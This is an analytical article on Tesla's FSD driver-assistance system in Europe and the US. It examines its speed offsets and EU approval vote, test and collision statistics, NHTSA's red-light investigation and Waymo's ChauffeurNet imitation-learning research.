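### Tesla's reasons

Traficom reports that Tesla gave two reasons for the offset, which lets the car exceed the detected speed limit. The first is that the system sometimes gets the limit wrong and would drive too slowly without the offset. The second is that a car keeping strictly to the limit could disrupt traffic when other drivers exceed it.

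The first reason reflects a real weakness in the technology, which can get the speed limit wrong. New cars in the EU must have a system that warns drivers about speeding, but it can win approval even if it fails to recognise the correct limit for 10% of the test distance, according to Auto Express. Tesla's own fixed-route tests in European cities also suggest this weakness. In one group of daytime drives, safety drivers took over at 33 of 248 digital speed signs.

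If the car reads a 50 km/h limit as 30, following other cars at 50 is legal and probably safer than driving at 30. But if the car has read the limit correctly and follows the others at 60, it is breaking the law. To justify the function as a correction for misread limits, Tesla would have to show that the detected limit was usually wrong when the function raised the car's maximum speed. To justify following traffic above the legal limit, it would have to show that breaking the limit with everyone else is safer than obeying it alone.

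### The 708 samples

To support its fifth request, Tesla drew 708 random samples from driving by its European engineering fleet. In every sample, the car was on a controlled-access road or a city street, with at least one other vehicle ahead or behind going the same way. Contextual speed had raised the maximum above the detected limit, and the car was exceeding that limit. Tesla then excluded samples in which either the car's speed or the median speed of the surrounding traffic was below 25 km/h, leaving 680.

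In 12 of the 680 samples (1.8%), the car was slightly faster than the median speed of the surrounding traffic, but it was never faster than the fastest vehicle. Tesla's summary differs slightly, reporting that the car stayed at or below the fastest vehicle's speed in 99.9% of cases, which would fit one exception in 708. A car that is faster than the fastest vehicle is also faster than the median, so the exception, if there was one, must be among the 28 low-speed samples that Tesla left out of the 680.

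These results don't show how often FSD speeds, because the study counted only samples in which the car was already speeding. A system that exceeds the limit on 1% of its journey and one that exceeds it on 60% would get identical results if both stayed with the traffic whenever they sped. The study also doesn't cover empty roads, since every sample has another vehicle nearby.

The comparison with nearby traffic is also easy to pass. A car on ordinary adaptive cruise control would usually be at or below the speed of the car in front, because it cannot drive faster for long in the same lane. Vehicles behind count too, and a driver stuck behind a Tesla doing 65 km/h on a 50 km/h road will also be doing about 65. If there is only one other vehicle, its speed is both the median and the maximum, so the two comparisons are the same.

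The function's design biases the result further. Contextual speed raises the Tesla's maximum speed when the surrounding cars are fast, so the study mostly contains moments when other drivers were speeding. The Tesla would probably rarely be the fastest car in such traffic.

Still, the study supports the narrower claim that when contextual speed lets FSD exceed the limit in traffic, the car seems to follow speeding drivers rather than lead them. About half the cars in any group are at or above the median speed, so a car that was above it in fewer than 2% of samples was usually among the slower ones. Tesla similarly claimed in a study released in September 2026 that cars using FSD match the speed of traffic and do not speed excessively, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times' *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026).

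Tesla also concludes that contextual speed "corrects for incorrect speed limit determination". The study cannot establish this, because it compares the car's speed with the limit the system detected, not the limit on the sign. The function may have been correcting for misread signs, or it may have been helping the car break the law after the system had read the signs correctly. Tesla could find out by using the recordings to look up the true limits for all 708 samples, which would take one person about 59 hours at five minutes each. It could then also report how far the car was above the true limit, which matters far more to a pedestrian than whether the other cars were faster.

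### Is a slow car a danger?

Tesla's second reason depends on an old question in road-safety research. In 1964 the American researcher David Solomon compared the speeds of cars in crashes on rural highways with the speeds of ordinary traffic. Cars near the average speed had the fewest crashes per mile, and the rate was higher for both much slower and much faster cars. People have cited this U-shaped curve ever since as evidence that drivers should keep up with traffic.

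Later researchers found problems with the slow end of the curve. Many of the slow cars were turning or had just joined the road, and Solomon relied largely on crash reports for the speeds of the cars that crashed. In the 1990s a team at the University of Adelaide reconstructed crashes on roads with a 60 km/h limit and compared the cars' speeds with those of cars that passed the same places without crashing, leaving out cars that were turning. The risk of an injury crash roughly doubled with each 5 km/h above 60, but slower cars showed no clear increase in risk.

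Neither study tested a car that drives exactly at the limit while others overtake it. On motorways, cars constantly overtake lorries, which in the EU have limiters that hold them to about 90 km/h. Tesla's reason is stronger on a two-lane road, where a driver stuck behind a car at the limit may try a risky overtake. Traficom looked closely at overtaking on these roads, but its concern was that FSD itself might overtake slower traffic where bends and hills hide oncoming cars.

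The harms of speeding are better established. A driver who reacts in one second and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 13 metres from 30 km/h. From 44 km/h, the same driver has barely begun to brake after 13 metres and is still going about 42 km/h. European Commission (2021) notes that pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are much more likely to die in a collision with a car than its occupants are, which is one of the main reasons for low limits in densely populated areas.

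The Commission also lists matching traffic among the main reasons people speed, along with being in a hurry, enjoying speed, boredom and not noticing. Two-thirds of Europeans (67%) admitted to speeding on a rural road in the previous 30 days. *Speed and Speeding* (2026), from EFA, an association of European driving schools, reports that the measured share of car drivers exceeding the limit ranged between countries from 24% to 77% on urban roads, 4% to 71% on rural roads and 1% to 66% on motorways. A car that follows the traffic will therefore break the law far more often in some countries than in others, even with identical software.

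Cars that follow the traffic also affect its speed. For example, one lane of a 50 km/h road might hold seven Teslas and three other cars whose drivers want to do 60. If the Teslas keep to the limit, they hold back any of the three behind them. If they follow the traffic and a fast driver is at the front, the whole line may do 60. A few cars that match the traffic make little difference, but if many manufacturers adopt the function, speeding drivers will set the pace for everyone else.

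### The objections from governments and safety groups

The Swedish Transport Administration made this kind of argument to the committee in an April 30 letter, which Reuters obtained through a freedom of information request. It wrote that automated systems that routinely exceed the limit could undermine the law and the safety benefits people expect from automation. It recommended that the committee reject FSD unless Tesla removed the ability to exceed limits. The Swedish Transport Agency, a separate body, casts the country's vote. It raised concerns with Tesla and the RDW, including at a two-hour meeting on June 4, but told Reuters it had not yet settled Sweden's position.

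Paragraph 5.3.7.4.9 of Regulation 171 forbids a system to let the driver set a default offset that takes the maximum speed above the detected limit, according to Auto.cz's *Tesla FSD znovu naráží na rychlostní limity*, which reports on ETSC's September paper. ETSC also says that the Dutch exemption did not cover the offset. Tesla's dossier supports this, since none of its five requests mentions an offset that the driver selects, and the fifth, on speed, describes only adjusting to surrounding traffic. If ETSC is right, the RDW approved something that the regulation bans and that Tesla had not asked to be exempt from.

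ETSC's objection to contextual speed is narrower. It accepts that a car may use the road's layout, markings and infrastructure to work out the limit, but not the speed of other cars, because speeding drivers are no guide to the legal limit. Europa Press' *Grupo de seguridad de la UE pide retrasar la votación* (2026) quotes ETSC's complaint that the function lets a car use other drivers' violations to justify its own, and its warning that approval would give every manufacturer a model for ignoring limits.

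This distinction would be hard to apply to an end-to-end network. Engineers can remove other cars' speed from the rule that sets the maximum, but the network still receives camera images of those cars and has learned how people drive among them, so it would still tend to keep up. The maximum would keep it from speeding only if the system had the right limit.

Traficom took a middle position in June. It viewed the system positively overall and did not dispute the safety benefits that Tesla claims. But it noted that the offset also allows intentional speeding, and that speeding is already very common in Finland. It also warned that a deep-learning system may struggle in situations it was not trained for. One such situation might be driving unusually fast for the surroundings because the driver chose a large offset. Finland has since approved the system.

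France has raised concerns about speeding and drivers' attention, and has said it will not authorise the system as it stands, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*. In September it began testing two cars to compare their performance on French roads with the data from Tesla and the Netherlands. Its transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, said the results should be ready before the vote, according to Fakti.bg's *EU postpones discussion on Tesla's Autopilot*.

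Countries that approved FSD have mostly said that the driver is responsible for speeding. An Estonian official told Reuters that speeding remained a concern, but that the driver bears the final responsibility under a supervised system. Denmark's road authority said the same. That makes the driver liable for fines, but people may still speed more when the car does it for them. Holding drivers responsible also assumes that they know the limit, which a test in Brussels cast doubt on.

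### The 55% figure from Brussels

In September 2026 many news outlets reported that FSD broke the limit 55% of the time in 30 km/h zones. The figure comes from a Belgian non-profit that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, which summarized its test in Johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026). The group drove one new Model 3 for about 400 km over three days in July. The test included 59 passes over 29 stretches of road with a 30 km/h limit in the Brussels region. The 55% is the share of those stretches, 16 of 29, on which the car exceeded the limit.

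The figure is therefore a share of places and does not show how much of the time the car was speeding. Even if the 29 places were a random sample of such streets, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere from about 38% to 72%, and Johanna.be did not choose them at random.

The widely repeated figure of 44 km/h is the average of the car's highest speeds at the 16 places where it exceeded the limit. Auto.cz's *Letní test FSD v Belgii ukázal problémy s dodržováním rychlostního limitu* explains that the group recorded the highest speed the car reached on each stretch. Reuters wrote that the car averaged 44 km/h, and Autoblog.nl's *Tesla FSD rijdt continu te hard in België* reported this as its average speed on those stretches, but its average speed there was lower. A typical peak of 14 km/h over a 30 km/h limit is still serious. Johanna.be cites a World Health Organization estimate that a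 pedestrian is almost six times as likely to die when hit at 44 km/h as at 30.

The car's use of wrong speed limits seems to explain the 55% figure better than ordinary human behaviour does, although the figure falls within EFA's range of 24% to 77% for European drivers on urban roads. The testers had set the speed offset to zero and switched contextual speed off, so neither function raised the ceiling. In many cases the car read a 30 km/h sign and briefly showed it on the screen, then displayed 50 km/h as the limit in force and chose its speed by that higher figure. The wrong limit appeared on about 90% of the stretches.

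The cameras read the sign but a later step discarded it, which is an unusual kind of recognition error. One possible explanation is that the software mishandles 30 zones, where the sign at the entrance applies to every street inside. If it treats the sign as applying only to the next stretch of road, or gives priority to an outdated map, it would return to the town limit of 50 within seconds. The signs were legible, since a Citroën C3 with a conventional sign reader showed the right limit throughout a similar test on the same stretches.

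Habits copied from human drivers may also have contributed. The displayed limit of 50 allowed the car to reach 44 km/h but didn't require it to, and the network may have driven at that speed because people do on such streets. In free-flowing traffic on clearly marked stretches, the share of places where the car sped rose to 59% and its average peak speed to about 46 km/h. Testing the car with the correct limit entered by hand would separate the two causes. If it then kept to 30 km/h, the wrong limit caused the speeding.

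Results were similar in residential zones with a 20 km/h limit. The car exceeded the limit in 5 of 12 zones, with an average peak of about 26 km/h, and displayed a limit that was too high in two-thirds of the zones. Johanna.be also reported that the car was generally cautious and courteous towards pedestrians and cyclists.

The Brussels errors weaken Tesla's first reason for exceeding the detected limit, which is that the system may detect a limit lower than the real one. In Brussels it detected limits that were too high, and letting the car exceed those can only make the error worse. With the old 50% offset, a car that mistook a 30 km/h zone for a 50 km/h road could have gone up to 75 km/h.

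The argument that the driver is responsible also looks weaker. The Flemish transport ministry, which approved FSD in Belgium, told Reuters that the driver "remains 100 per cent responsible" and must step in if the system misapplies a rule. But a driver who misses the sign and checks the screen will see 50 and have no reason to brake. Johanna.be compared this to a passenger who keeps assuring the driver that the limit is 50.

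### Tesla's collision statistics

Tesla's reply to these objections is that FSD has fewer collisions than people do. In North America in 2025, its rate of major collisions on non-highway roads was 40% to 69% lower, depending on the type of road, than that of Teslas driven manually with active safety features. These figures combine everything that FSD and its supervising driver do, so fewer collisions overall would not show that matching traffic is safer than keeping to the limit. For example, FSD could be safer than people because it never looks at a phone, and could be safer still if it drove more slowly.

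Tesla also says its fleet-wide comparisons do not control for traffic density, weather and road surface, time of day and lighting, or the difficulty of the situation. Drivers choose when to turn FSD on, so if they drive by hand in snow or through complicated junctions, the manual figures will include more of the dangerous driving. Tesla says readers should treat the results as associations, not estimates of cause. It considers road type a reasonable substitute for some of the missing factors, since busy streets and motorways differ in predictable ways, but this still groups a rainy night with a sunny morning on the same motorway.

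The impression given by the first European figures depends heavily on how they are presented. Tesla North (2026), a fan site, relayed Tesla's claim that FSD had 3.5 times fewer collisions than manual driving in the Netherlands between April 10 and June 5.

| Road | Driving | Distance (million km) | Collisions | Collisions per million km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | FSD | 16.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Highway | Manual | 158.7 | 33 | 0.21 |
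| Other roads | FSD | 7.0 | 3 | 0.43 |
| Other roads | Manual | 152.9 | 109 | 0.71 |

The 3.5 figure combines both types of road. But FSD drove 70% of its distance on highways, where collisions are rarer, while manual drivers drove only 51% of theirs there. At the manual collision rates for each type of road, FSD's distance would have resulted in about 8.4 collisions. FSD had 3, or 2.8 times fewer.

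The collision counts are also small. At the manual rate, FSD would have had about 5 collisions on other roads, and chance alone would produce 3 or fewer about 27% of the time. Chance alone would produce a combined result this low only about 3% of the time, but factors that Tesla does not control for could still affect it. The data also come from the first eight weeks, when new users may have been especially careful. The dispute over speed mostly concerns towns and rural roads, where there is the least evidence.

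In July Tesla raised its claim to 5.2 times fewer collisions with FSD than with manual driving, across five countries and for the period up to July 26. It counted manual driving only from the date each country approved FSD, so both sets of figures cover the same months. zecar advised caution until someone outside Tesla verified the figures.

The RDW said in June that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million km on Dutch roads with the system "without any relevant incidents". Tesla counted three collisions in 23.6 million km over what seems to be about the same period. Either the RDW did not consider those collisions relevant, perhaps because they were minor or another driver caused them, or it was using different data.

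Evidence from the engineering fleet is weaker still. Tesla's test drivers covered about 1 million miles in Europe with FSD and had no collision that Tesla attributes to the system. The operators who recorded Golden Manual driving also had none, over nearly twice the distance. Manual drivers in North America have about one major collision per 2 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have about a 61% chance of driving 1 million miles without one.

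Other critics question what Tesla is comparing FSD with. Six days after the Dutch approval, ETSC asked the RDW, in *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), for evidence of benefits beyond those of equipment already compulsory in the EU, such as automatic emergency braking. ETSC cited American insurance research from 2024 that found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. It also asked whether the RDW had tested FSD in other countries.

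ETSC's question bears on Article 39, which requires the new system to be at least as safe as a system that meets the existing rules. The natural comparison is with a car that has the same emergency braking and an approved assistance system that keeps to the detected limit. Tesla instead compares FSD mainly with people driving Teslas by hand. It could test the effect of speed more directly by switching on contextual speed in a random half of its European cars and comparing the two halves.

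### The compromise and the vote

Tesla made some concessions in the autumn. Germany had made its support conditional on a smaller offset and a new name, because its transport ministry considered "Full Self-Driving" misleading. Tesla began using the name Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe in October. On November 3 the RDW confirmed that the maximum offset had fallen from 50% to 10%, according to *Tesla schimbă regulile pentru șoferii din Europa. Ce restricții apar*, which cites Electrek. The offset also resets to zero each time the driver starts the car.

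The table shows what the change means where the car has the right limit and where it doesn't.

| True limit (km/h) | Limit the car has detected | Old ceiling (50%) | New ceiling (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 150 | 110 |
| 30 | 30 | 45 | 33 |
| 30 | 50 | 75 | 55 |
| 50 | 30 | 45 | 33 |
| 120 | 80 | 120 | 88 |

The first two rows show the cases that regulators and reporters have discussed, and the improvement there is large. The third row is the Brussels error, which the compromise makes less dangerous but does not remove. In the last two rows, the car has read the limit as too low, which was the first reason Tesla gave for the offset. A 10% offset hardly helps there, so the driver has to press the accelerator or take over. The remaining offset is mainly useful for keeping up with traffic slightly over the limit.

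The automatic reset may also answer ETSC's legal point. Regulation 171 forbids a *default* offset, and Tesla could argue that a setting that disappears at the end of each drive is not a default. ETSC could reply that the driver still sets an offset and the car still exceeds the limit. Sweden's Transport Administration had asked Tesla to remove the function, which a 10% cap does not do.

The status of contextual speed is less certain. The RDW said that other speed-related functions are now off by default but did not name them, according to UA.News' *Tesla limits driver-assistance speeding in Europe*. Contextual speed is probably one of them. If so, a driver can still turn it on, and following a line of speeding cars would then be partly the driver's choice. The RDW called the whole update minor and said it had found no adverse consequences.

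The committee has not yet voted. It discussed the system in June and October, then moved its next meeting from December 1 to December 15, according to ecomento's *EU verschiebt Beratungen über Zulassung von Teslas Fahrassistenzsystem* (2026). The draft agenda lists a "possible vote" for the first time. Grassi reported on December 2 that the meeting was still planned for the 15th (*Le système de conduite assistée de Tesla en Europe devra attendre*).

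Approval needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, with at least 65% of the EU's population. The twelve countries that have approved the system have roughly 130 million of the EU's 450 million people, or 29%. Germany, which has said it will vote in favour, would raise that to about 47%. Tesla would then need countries with some 80 million more people. If France stays opposed, Spain and Poland together would be just enough to meet both conditions. Some of the twelve might not vote in favour, because a country can recognise the Dutch approval and still vote against it. In June, Estonia had recognised it but had not decided how to vote.

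If the committee rejects the system, the Dutch approval will lapse after six months and the other countries will have to withdraw theirs, according to the Danish road authority.

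## Red lights, wrong lanes and unfamiliar traffic law

Owners' complaints and crash reports describe Teslas with FSD engaged driving off while their traffic light was still red and turning into oncoming lanes. On October 7, 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into such violations (PE25012). People speed every day, but they seldom do either of these things. Few of the drivers in Tesla's clips can have done them, so copying is a weaker explanation here than it is for rolling stops or speeding.

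### The 58 incidents

The investigation covers every Tesla equipped with FSD, an estimated 2,882,566 cars, according to the document that opened it, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025). The agency began with 58 reported incidents, 44 from owners' complaints and the rest from news stories and from crash reports that carmakers must file under a standing order. Fourteen of the incidents were crashes, which injured 23 people and killed nobody.

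| What the car reportedly did | Complaints | Crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran a red light, or failed to detect or display it correctly | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entered or tried to enter lanes for oncoming traffic | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Went straight from a turn-only lane, or turned from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The numbers in the table happen to add up to 58, but the categories overlap because some complaints alleged more than one kind of failure.

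In the red-light complaints, owners said the car drove off before the light changed, did not stop fully, or showed the wrong light colour on its screen. In the six crash reports, the car entered the intersection against the light and collided with other vehicles. Four of these crashes caused injuries. In at least some cases, FSD appeared to stop completely and then drive on while the light was still red.

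Several incidents took place at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA looked into them with the Maryland Transportation Authority and the State Police and concluded that the problem "may be repeatable". The agency understands that Tesla has since acted to fix the problem at that intersection, but it does not describe the fix.

The reports are not enough to estimate how often FSD runs red lights. Tesla says its North American customers drove over 700 million miles with FSD on non-highway roads in 2025. If their cars met one red light every two miles, they would have met about 350 million. Running one in 10,000 would mean 35,000 violations in a year, while NHTSA's file contains 25 red-light reports. Most owners whose car starts to run a light presumably brake and never report it to the agency.

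### What NHTSA asked Tesla for

By December 3, when NHTSA sent Tesla its request for information, the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. These 80 reports may cover fewer than 80 incidents, because an owner may complain about a crash that Tesla has also reported. Complaints had risen from 44 to 62. *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026), an Associated Press story, described the change as 62 complaints, "up from 58 reported incidents", but the 58 included reports of every kind.

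Publicity probably caused much of that rise. NHTSA's letter lists the complaints by reference number. The 44 lowest-numbered complaints are spread over a range of about 98,000 numbers, while the next 18 fall within about 9,000, and 11 of those within 1,250. If the agency numbers complaints in order of arrival, the later ones came in a burst. That would fit owners reading about the investigation and sending in their own stories, so the burst is poor evidence that FSD was getting worse.

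The letter contains eleven numbered requests. For every incident involving a crash, NHTSA wanted a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. It was to include:

- how the software classified each signal, sign and lane marking, and whether it was right
- whether that classification conflicted with the car's map data
- what the car planned to do, and what it showed the driver
- when the car stopped and set off again
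- what the driver did with the wheel and pedals

NHTSA also asked for the miles driven each month with FSD engaged and not engaged, which would let it calculate violation rates. Tesla had to state whether an attentive driver could have prevented each crash, because the agency's main concern is whether FSD acts too suddenly for people to supervise it. For example, a car that pulls away from a red light at 2 metres per second squared is 6 metres past the line after about 2.4 seconds. A driver who brakes hard after 1.5 seconds stops about 3 metres past the line, but one glancing at the navigation screen may already be in the path of crossing traffic.

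A company that does not answer NHTSA fully and on time risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day. Tesla's deadline was January 19, 2026, and it asked for more time a week before. In *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), NHTSA extended the deadline for ten of the eleven answers to February 23. Tesla said a keyword search of its records had returned many items unrelated to traffic violations, and that 8,313 remained for staff to check by hand, at about 300 a day. The Irish Times' *Tesla reviewing 8,313 potential self-driving traffic violations* (2026) could therefore mislead anyone who read only the headline, because Tesla expected to discard most of these records.

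Tesla also said it could prepare detailed answers for only about ten incidents a week. In later memos with the same title, NHTSA gave Tesla until March 9 to hand over vehicle data and video, and moved the deadline for Tesla's account of its own tests and software changes to April 13. It also set a series of deadlines for the crash timelines, the last on April 17.

The investigation still seems to be open. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a crash on October 13, lists the investigation's opening but no outcome. NHTSA opened a separate investigation in October 2024 into how FSD performs in sun glare, fog and other poor visibility, and in March 2026 upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall.

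### Why a car might leave on red

A driver waiting at a red light can usually see signs besides the light of whose turn it is. The cross traffic stops, the cars alongside begin to move, and the car in front pulls away. In most clips, all of these happen at about the time the driver's light turns green.

A car running FSD might be waiting at a red light to go straight when the left-turn lane beside it gets a green arrow and the cars there start to move. FSD might mistake the arrow for its own signal, which would be a recognition error. Or it might have learned to go when the cars beside it go, which would be causal confusion, a reliance on something that usually accompanies the real reason for an action. Both would look the same to a passenger, because the car would stop properly, wait, and then drive into the intersection on red.

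When a car stops completely at a red light and then sets off, either explanation fits better than a copied habit. Stopping first loses most of the time that running the light would save, and people who run lights more often do so without stopping. Grading the clips should also remove most of the few bad examples.

But a network may still copy a rare mistake. If one in 10,000 recorded drivers set off early at a red light, and the 90% accurate grader checked all the clips, about one accepted clip in 90,000 would still show the mistake. A network that always takes the most likely action would never copy it, but one that picks actions in proportion to how often they appear in the accepted clips would do so about 3,900 times over 350 million red lights.

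But those cases would be scattered across the country, so the repeats in Joppa matter. If 25 red-light incidents fell at random on 10,000 equally busy intersections, the chance that any two would share an intersection is only about 3%. Far more Teslas pass through some intersections than others, which raises the chance somewhat. Still, several failures in one place suggest that something there caused them, such as the position of the lights, the angle of the road or a mistake in the map. Copying could produce the same pattern only if people often ran that light too.

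The remedy also depends on the cause. At stop signs, most of Tesla's clips show the behaviour it wants to remove. At an intersection with a separate turn arrow, nearly all the recorded drivers wait correctly, so Tesla only needs to give more weight to clips in which a driver waits while the next lane moves off. If 20 of 1,000 clips show this, giving each one ten times the weight raises their share of the training from 2% to 17%. Training would then penalise the network much more for relying on the neighbouring cars.

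### How to tell a copied habit from a recognition error

Tesla could tell these causes apart by replaying a recorded failure through the same software version and changing one detail of the images at a time. The table shows the results each cause would produce for a car that set off on red beside a moving turn lane.

| Check | Copied habit | Recognition error | Causal confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
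| Colour that the software logged for the car's own light | Red | Green or unknown | Usually red |
| Replay with the car's own red light made larger and clearer | Still sets off | Waits | Probably still sets off |
| Replay with the cars in the next lane held still | Still sets off | Still sets off | Waits |
| Training clips of similar scenes | Some drivers set off on red | Drivers wait | Drivers wait, but usually leave together with the next lane |

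In an end-to-end policy, the part of the software that draws the traffic light on the screen may be separate from the part that decides when to go, so a car could display a red light correctly while its driving commands depended mostly on the surrounding cars. A logged colour of "red" therefore rules out only the simplest kind of recognition error, and the replays are needed to learn more.

The strongest evidence for or against copying would still come from retraining the network without the clips in which people ran red lights.

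NHTSA's letter covers the first row of the table well, because the agency asks what the software perceived, whether that was correct, and what the car planned to do. It also asks for Tesla's tests and simulations, which might include replays. However, none of the eleven requests mentions training clips, so the agency could establish that a car misread a light but would have difficulty proving that it had learned from human drivers to run one.

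Outsiders don't have the logs or the clips and may never get them, because companies can ask NHTSA to treat their answers as confidential business information. In the investigation of poor visibility, NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla claimed confidentiality for an entire response, so the agency published no version of it. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents on that investigation's page were completely redacted or were Tesla's requests for redaction.

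An owner could still learn something by driving repeatedly through an intersection where the car had failed, ready to brake, and noting whether it set off only when the cars in the next lane did. This would not show whether the car had misread an arrow or reacted to the other cars, because on a real road the arrow changes and the cars move together.

### Late yellows and rolling turns

Other red-light violations look more like human driving. A driver going 45 mph covers about 80 metres during a 4-second yellow light, but needs about 88 metres to stop gently, assuming one second to react and braking at 3 metres per second squared. A driver who is between 80 and 88 metres from the intersection when the light turns yellow must either brake harder than is comfortable or enter just after the light turns red, and many choose to keep going.

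A network trained on their clips could learn the same choice, and would face it more often if it had also learned to speed. At 50 mph, a car can cover about 89 metres before the light turns red but needs about 106 to stop gently, so the stretch of road where a driver can do neither grows from 7 metres to 16. Tesla's recall of February 2023 covered four situations, including yellow lights.

Driving systems are also likely to copy human habits when turning right on red. Where American law allows the turn, drivers must stop first, but many only slow down, much as they do at stop signs. Some owners complained to NHTSA that their car "failed to stop fully" at a red light. If those cars were turning right, they may have been copying this habit. The agency does not divide the reports by the direction the car was going. Doing so, and recording how long each light had been red, would show which cases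 resemble human habits.

### Wrong lanes

The lane incidents probably have several causes too. NHTSA describes cars that entered oncoming lanes during or after a turn, crossed double yellow lines while going straight, and tried to turn onto a road past wrong-way signs. Sober drivers very rarely turn into oncoming traffic, and a grader would easily spot a clip of one doing so. Misread markings or an outdated map are more plausible causes than imitation, especially at wide intersections with worn paint.

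Crossing a double yellow line is different, because people fairly often do it to get around a parked van or a cyclist. Graders would probably accept many clips of this as good driving. A network could learn the manoeuvre from them and then use it where no recorded driver would have, such as when there is nothing to get around or a car is coming the other way.

Some human drivers also go straight from a turn-only lane, either because they notice the arrow too late or because they want to get past a queue. If FSD did this mainly when the other lanes were full, copying would be the likely cause. If it did so on empty roads, it probably missed the arrow or had a wrong map of the lanes. NHTSA asked for the map version at each location, which would help identify map errors.

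### Bus lanes, cycle paths and foreign rules

Outside the United States, a car may also break a rule that the drivers in its clips never had to follow. This may partly explain the weakest result in Tesla's European fixed-route tests. Tesla reports that FSD passed 92.85% of 1,329 tests on keeping out of bus lanes, failing 95. As with the stop signs, a test failed only if the safety driver intervened. But a car in a bus lane breaks the rule for many seconds, which gives the driver time to notice, so this figure is probably closer to the real compliance rate than the stop-sign figure.

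American cities also have bus lanes that cars may not normally use, but European cities differ in how many they have and how they mark them. Some European bus lanes are red, others have only a painted word in the local language, and many are reserved only at certain hours. A network trained on few such markings may treat a bus lane as an ordinary lane, which is closer to a recognition error than to a mismatch in traffic law.

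Some bus lanes are reserved only during the day, so clips recorded in the evening may show people using them lawfully. A network that ignores the signs will copy those drivers at noon too. Other people use bus lanes illegally to get past traffic jams, and if the network learned from them, its violations should be concentrated in heavy traffic. Tesla could compare its 95 failures with the hours on the signs and the traffic in the other lanes to see which explanation fits.

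Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*, a Swedish report, mentions a Tesla that drove onto a cycle path in Copenhagen, a city on Tesla's own test routes. Copenhagen has many wide, paved cycle tracks beside the road, and a network trained mostly on American streets could mistake one for a narrow traffic lane. Nothing suggests that the car was following another country's law, since American drivers are not allowed to drive on cycle paths either.

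Turning right on red, which many European countries forbid, would be a cleaner test because a car can detect the light correctly and still apply the wrong rule. If FSD did it more often in Munich than German drivers do, it would almost certainly have learned the habit from American clips. Tesla's Golden Manual recordings should reduce the risk if they include enough drivers waiting at a red light with a clear road to the right.

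China would be a harder test than Europe. Tesla lists it among the countries where FSD is available. Its road signs are in Chinese, and its cities also reserve some bus lanes at set hours. The main results in Tesla's European dossier come from North America and Europe, so they cannot show how well the system has learned Chinese rules. Digital Trends reports that China's first mandatory standard for automated driving, which takes effect in July 2027, calls for testing by independent organisations. But the standard does not cover FSD, which is Level 2 on the industry's scale. It applies to Levels 3 and 4, where the car watches the road instead of the driver for at least part of a trip.

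### What Tesla has changed

Tesla has made at least two changes since the American reports began. One is the fix in Joppa. If Tesla corrected its map of that intersection, the fix would not help elsewhere, but if it added new training clips, the car's behaviour could improve at every similar intersection. The other is a general update to FSD, which Tesla released in the week NHTSA announced the investigation, according to TribLive. That update may not have been related to red lights.

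NHTSA asked Tesla to describe every relevant change and any "expected and/or actual reductions" in violations that followed. The agency agreed that Tesla could limit this part of its answer to FSD (Supervised) and leave out the earlier FSD Beta. Knowing whether cars ran more or fewer red lights after the network replaced the hand-written code would be useful evidence about copying, and the omission makes that harder to learn.

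The number of reports to NHTSA cannot show whether violations have fallen, because it rises with publicity and with the number of cars using FSD. A proper comparison would count violations per million miles for each software version on similar roads, including cases where the driver braked in time to prevent one. NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage and the software version in each reported incident, but interventions that owners did not report are in Tesla's logs.

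## Waymo's penalties for bad driving on top of imitation

Researchers at Waymo and Google have described a method that trains a network on recorded human driving but also penalises it whenever it does something bad, such as hitting a parked car. In the published research, the penalties reduce collisions and driving off the road, but they don't cover speeding or rolling stops. Waymo says its current robotaxis also have checks for traffic law, but by January 2026 schools in Austin and Atlanta had recorded its cars illegally passing stopped school buses 32 times.

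### ChauffeurNet and the limits of copying experts

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network on about 26 million examples of driving by people they call experts, taken five times a second from about 60 days of continuous driving. The network received a drawing of the scene from above rather than camera images. A separate perception system and a map supplied the drawing, which covered an area 80 metres square and showed lanes, stop signs, traffic lights, speed limits and boxes for other road users. From this the network planned the car's path for the next two seconds.

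Imitation alone was not enough, even when the model did not have to handle perception. On a narrow street with a parked vehicle, the car would get stuck behind the vehicle or hit it when it could have steered around. The researchers attribute these failures to distribution shift as small errors accumulated.

Waymo's researchers also found that a network can learn a shortcut at stop signs. The drawing given to the network included the car's own recent positions, and in the recordings a driver near a stop sign is already slowing down. The network can therefore learn to stop only when the car is already slowing. When the network drives by itself, nothing starts the slowing, so the car never stops. The researchers hid the past positions in half of the training examples so that the network had to rely on other cues. Without that step, the car would have run stop signs even though every expert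 had obeyed them, and an observer could easily have mistaken this for a copied habit.

To teach the car to recover from errors, the researchers altered recorded paths. They shifted the car by up to half a metre in each direction at the midpoint, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and drew a smooth path back to where the driver had ended up. Some of these artificial paths hit other vehicles or left the road, and the researchers kept them because the recordings contained no collisions to learn from. Each altered example counted a tenth as much as a real one in training, so that the network would not learn to wander.

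The researchers then added new losses, which are scores that training makes as small as possible. For each moment of the planned path, the network estimates the probability that its car will cover each point of the drawing. The collision loss adds up these probabilities for every point that another object occupies. Each point is a 20 cm square, so a plan that is certain to overlap a parked car by 2 square metres adds 50 to the sum, and a 50% chance of the same overlap adds 25. Another loss does the same for points off the road, and a third penalises straying from the shape of the recorded path, whatever the speed. In the final version, they also switched off the imitation losses for a random half of the examples.

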